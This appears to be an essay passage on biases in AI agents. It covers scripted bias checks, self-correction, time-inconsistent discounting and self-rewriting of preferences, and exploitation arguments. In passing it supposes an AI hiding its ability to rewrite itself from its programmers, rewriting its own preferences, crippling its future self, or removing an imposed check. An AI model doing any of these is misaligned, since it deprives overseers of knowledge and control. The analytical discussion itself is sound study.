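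Someone asked Herd why this would work better than a note on a person's desk saying "spend ten minutes on the evidence against". Herd answered that people have to care enough to follow the note, whereas code can run the check every time. Timing may matter too, and code can control exactly when a reminder appears. In Anthropic's experiments with Claude Mythos 5, a reminder about which systems the model could touch worked much better immediately before its next step than three steps earlier.

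The questioner then objected that developers will probably train the whole agent, including its check, to perform well. If the check improves performance, training should teach the model to do something similar without a script, and if the check hurts performance, training will work against it. Herd replied that developers might not train the whole system together, because training on very long tasks is expensive. He also expected that a check run only on important questions would do little harm to performance.

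The questioner's argument works well for tasks that end in a clear success or failure. It works less well for a ten-year research strategy, where a check might greatly improve the agent's beliefs but no reward would arrive in time to reinforce it. Training wouldn't produce the check, but it could still weaken it, because checking takes time and developers can easily reward speed. The agent might learn to list three weak objections and carry on. Assigning the check to a separate copy that isn't rewarded for speed would reduce this danger, provided the agent couldn't ignore the copy's findings.

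Herd also considers whether an advanced agent would try to remove the check. He thinks it might come to value the check as part of itself, or resent it as a limit on its freedom of thought.

### Would a capable AI correct itself?

Byrnes thinks a sufficiently smart AI may not need good habits imposed on it. In *Valence & Beliefs*, he predicts that it would see the value of accurate beliefs and seek out good methods of reasoning or invent its own. It would end up with "a giant suite of learned metacognitive habits" that compensated for motivated reasoning and the halo effect.

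The AI would need feedback to correct these biases. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who soon find out whether it rained. Their estimates of the chance of rain are well calibrated, so it rains on about 70% of the days when they say 70%. But being careful in one subject doesn't guarantee being careful in another. Forecasters are overconfident when they answer general knowledge questions, and doctors, like their patients, judge equivalent treatments differently depending on whether they read about survival rates or death rates.

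An AI would also have to want to be right. Byrnes points out that almost everyone likes the idea of having accurate beliefs, and an AI that wanted its project to succeed would have a practical reason to look for flaws. But, as with the widget designer, that wish competes with how unpleasant it is to think about each particular flaw.

The hardest part of correcting a bias may be noticing it, because motivated reasoning interferes with the search for errors. People are generally unaware of how biased they are. An AI with the same problem might check the plans it already doubts but not the one it prefers, then treat those checks as evidence that it was very careful.

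Unlike a person, an AI could test itself for bias without relying on introspection. To check for anchoring, it could give the same question to a copy that hadn't seen the anchor and compare the answers. To check for motivated reasoning, it could give the evidence to a copy with no stake in the project, much as Anthropic did when it investigated Claude Mythos 5. These comparisons would also show how large the bias was, which matters because, as Byrnes notes, people who try to correct for the halo effect can overcorrect. But the AI would still have to run the test and accept an unwelcome result.

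Byrnes's prediction therefore seems right for subjects with regular feedback and for anchoring, since an AI would rarely have a reason to want an anchored answer. It is less convincing for motivated reasoning about long-term plans, where feedback is scarce and the AI may not want to look for it. Scripted checks would be most useful there.

### Would an AI remove its own inconsistency?

An AI with hyperbolic discounting has a more direct reason to correct itself, because it can foresee that it will abandon its own plans. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of an agent that will have to choose on Tuesday between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. The agent divides the value of a reward by 1 + t, where t is the delay in days. On Monday, the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday, the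 16 has its full value and the 30 is worth only 15, so it takes the 16.

On Monday, the agent would like to stop this from happening. If it can rewrite its preferences, it can change its discount factor to:

1 / (1 + t + m)

Here m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday, m is 1, so the 16 is worth 16 / 2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30 / 3 = 10, as on Monday. The agent now waits, because 10 is more than 8.

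In effect, the agent keeps using Monday's discount curve. Strotz's proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to agents that restart the same curve each day. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove more generally that an agent is consistent if the relative weights it gives to future dates never change, whatever those weights are. Oddly, the agent that keeps Monday's curve becomes more patient with age. On the first day, a one-day wait halves a reward's value to it, but after 100 days the same wait reduces the value by only about 1%.

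Lattimore and Hutter also show that inconsistency can leave an agent with nothing. In their example, a prize is worth 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two steps, and so on. An agent that cares only about the present step and the next one will always prefer to wait one more step, so it never collects the prize. An exponential discounter with a g of 0.9 would wait two steps and collect 3/4. However, Lattimore and Hutter think serious problems of this kind are rare in game-playing agents, probably because few games have such rewards. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, can't do much harm.

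Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AI might leave its preferences alone, at least at first:

- Its programmers may have prevented it from changing them.
- It may dislike the change itself, or find that it conflicts with another goal.
- It may be able to control its future self in other ways, as a person might promise a flatmate $1,000 if he doesn't clean his room tomorrow. An AI could even make its future self less intelligent, so that it would rely on earlier instructions.
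- It may not want its programmers to discover that it can rewrite itself.
- It may be too busy. In an expanding universe, even a few nanoseconds' delay puts some resources permanently out of reach.
- Its clock may be unreliable as a standard, because time passes at different rates near a black hole or at very high speeds.

The last two would matter only to an AI with ambitions in space, but the first could easily apply to a brain-like AGI whose programmers wanted to keep its motivations fixed. An AI might also fail to notice that it was inconsistent and so see nothing to correct, like the person Miller and Yampolskiy describe who sincerely plans every day to clean his room tomorrow.

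The formula also assumes that the AI has a single discount curve to rewrite. If the inconsistency came from averaging several learners with different time scales, the AI would have to change how it combined them. If the inconsistency came from poor forecasts, the AI would need a better world model.

Another common argument is that other agents would exploit an inconsistent AI until it corrected the inconsistency. Suppose the agent in the example is due to receive the 16 on Tuesday. On Monday, a trader offers to exchange it for 30 on Wednesday for a fee of 1, and the agent accepts. On Tuesday, the trader offers to reverse the exchange for a fee of 0.5, and the agent accepts. It ends up with the 16 it was already due, minus 1.5 in fees.

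Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, thinks a broader version of this argument is too strong. A weakness harms an agent only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means to do so. Anyone who wants to cheat an AI could lie to it instead, and perfectly consistent preferences wouldn't protect it from that. Perfect consistency also takes a lot of computation, which might be better spent on other things, such as understanding financial markets. Bales points out that company boards that vote by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet they survive fierce competition.

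Bales expects capable AIs to become more consistent mainly in situations they often meet, especially where someone is likely to exploit them. He doubts that we should assume an AI would rewrite itself to avoid exploitation. An AI that traded with strangers every day would therefore face much more pressure to discount consistently than one that worked alone on a research project. But the research AI could still do worse if it kept abandoning good plans, so it would have some reason to change. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers not to rely on an AI correcting itself and to choose consistent preferences from the start, if they can.

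### Errors that people wouldn't recognise

In *Biased AI heuistics*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests that an AI that lost its human biases might acquire others that are harder to deal with. People understand human biases fairly well, and they can reason about an ideal agent that makes no mistakes. They would find it harder to predict or control a very capable AI that relied on unfamiliar shortcuts.

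Armstrong's example is an AI that is underconfident and changes its mind too quickly. People would probably notice if it did this all the time, but they might not if it did so only in some subjects or in response to certain kinds of information. One reader replied that shortcuts are easier to compute than ideal reasoning, so they might also be easier to predict. That seems plausible for a shortcut that someone has identified, but people would first have to find it in a trained network.

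Another exchange was about whether programmers could avoid the problem by giving an AI human shortcuts. Armstrong answered that the shortcuts might come from machine learning rather than programmers, and that an AI that started with human shortcuts might rapidly change them. If so, the self-correction that Byrnes hopes for could make an AI more accurate overall but make its remaining mistakes harder to foresee. People checking such an AI would need to compare its answers with the truth across many subjects, because they couldn't use a list of known human errors to decide where to look.
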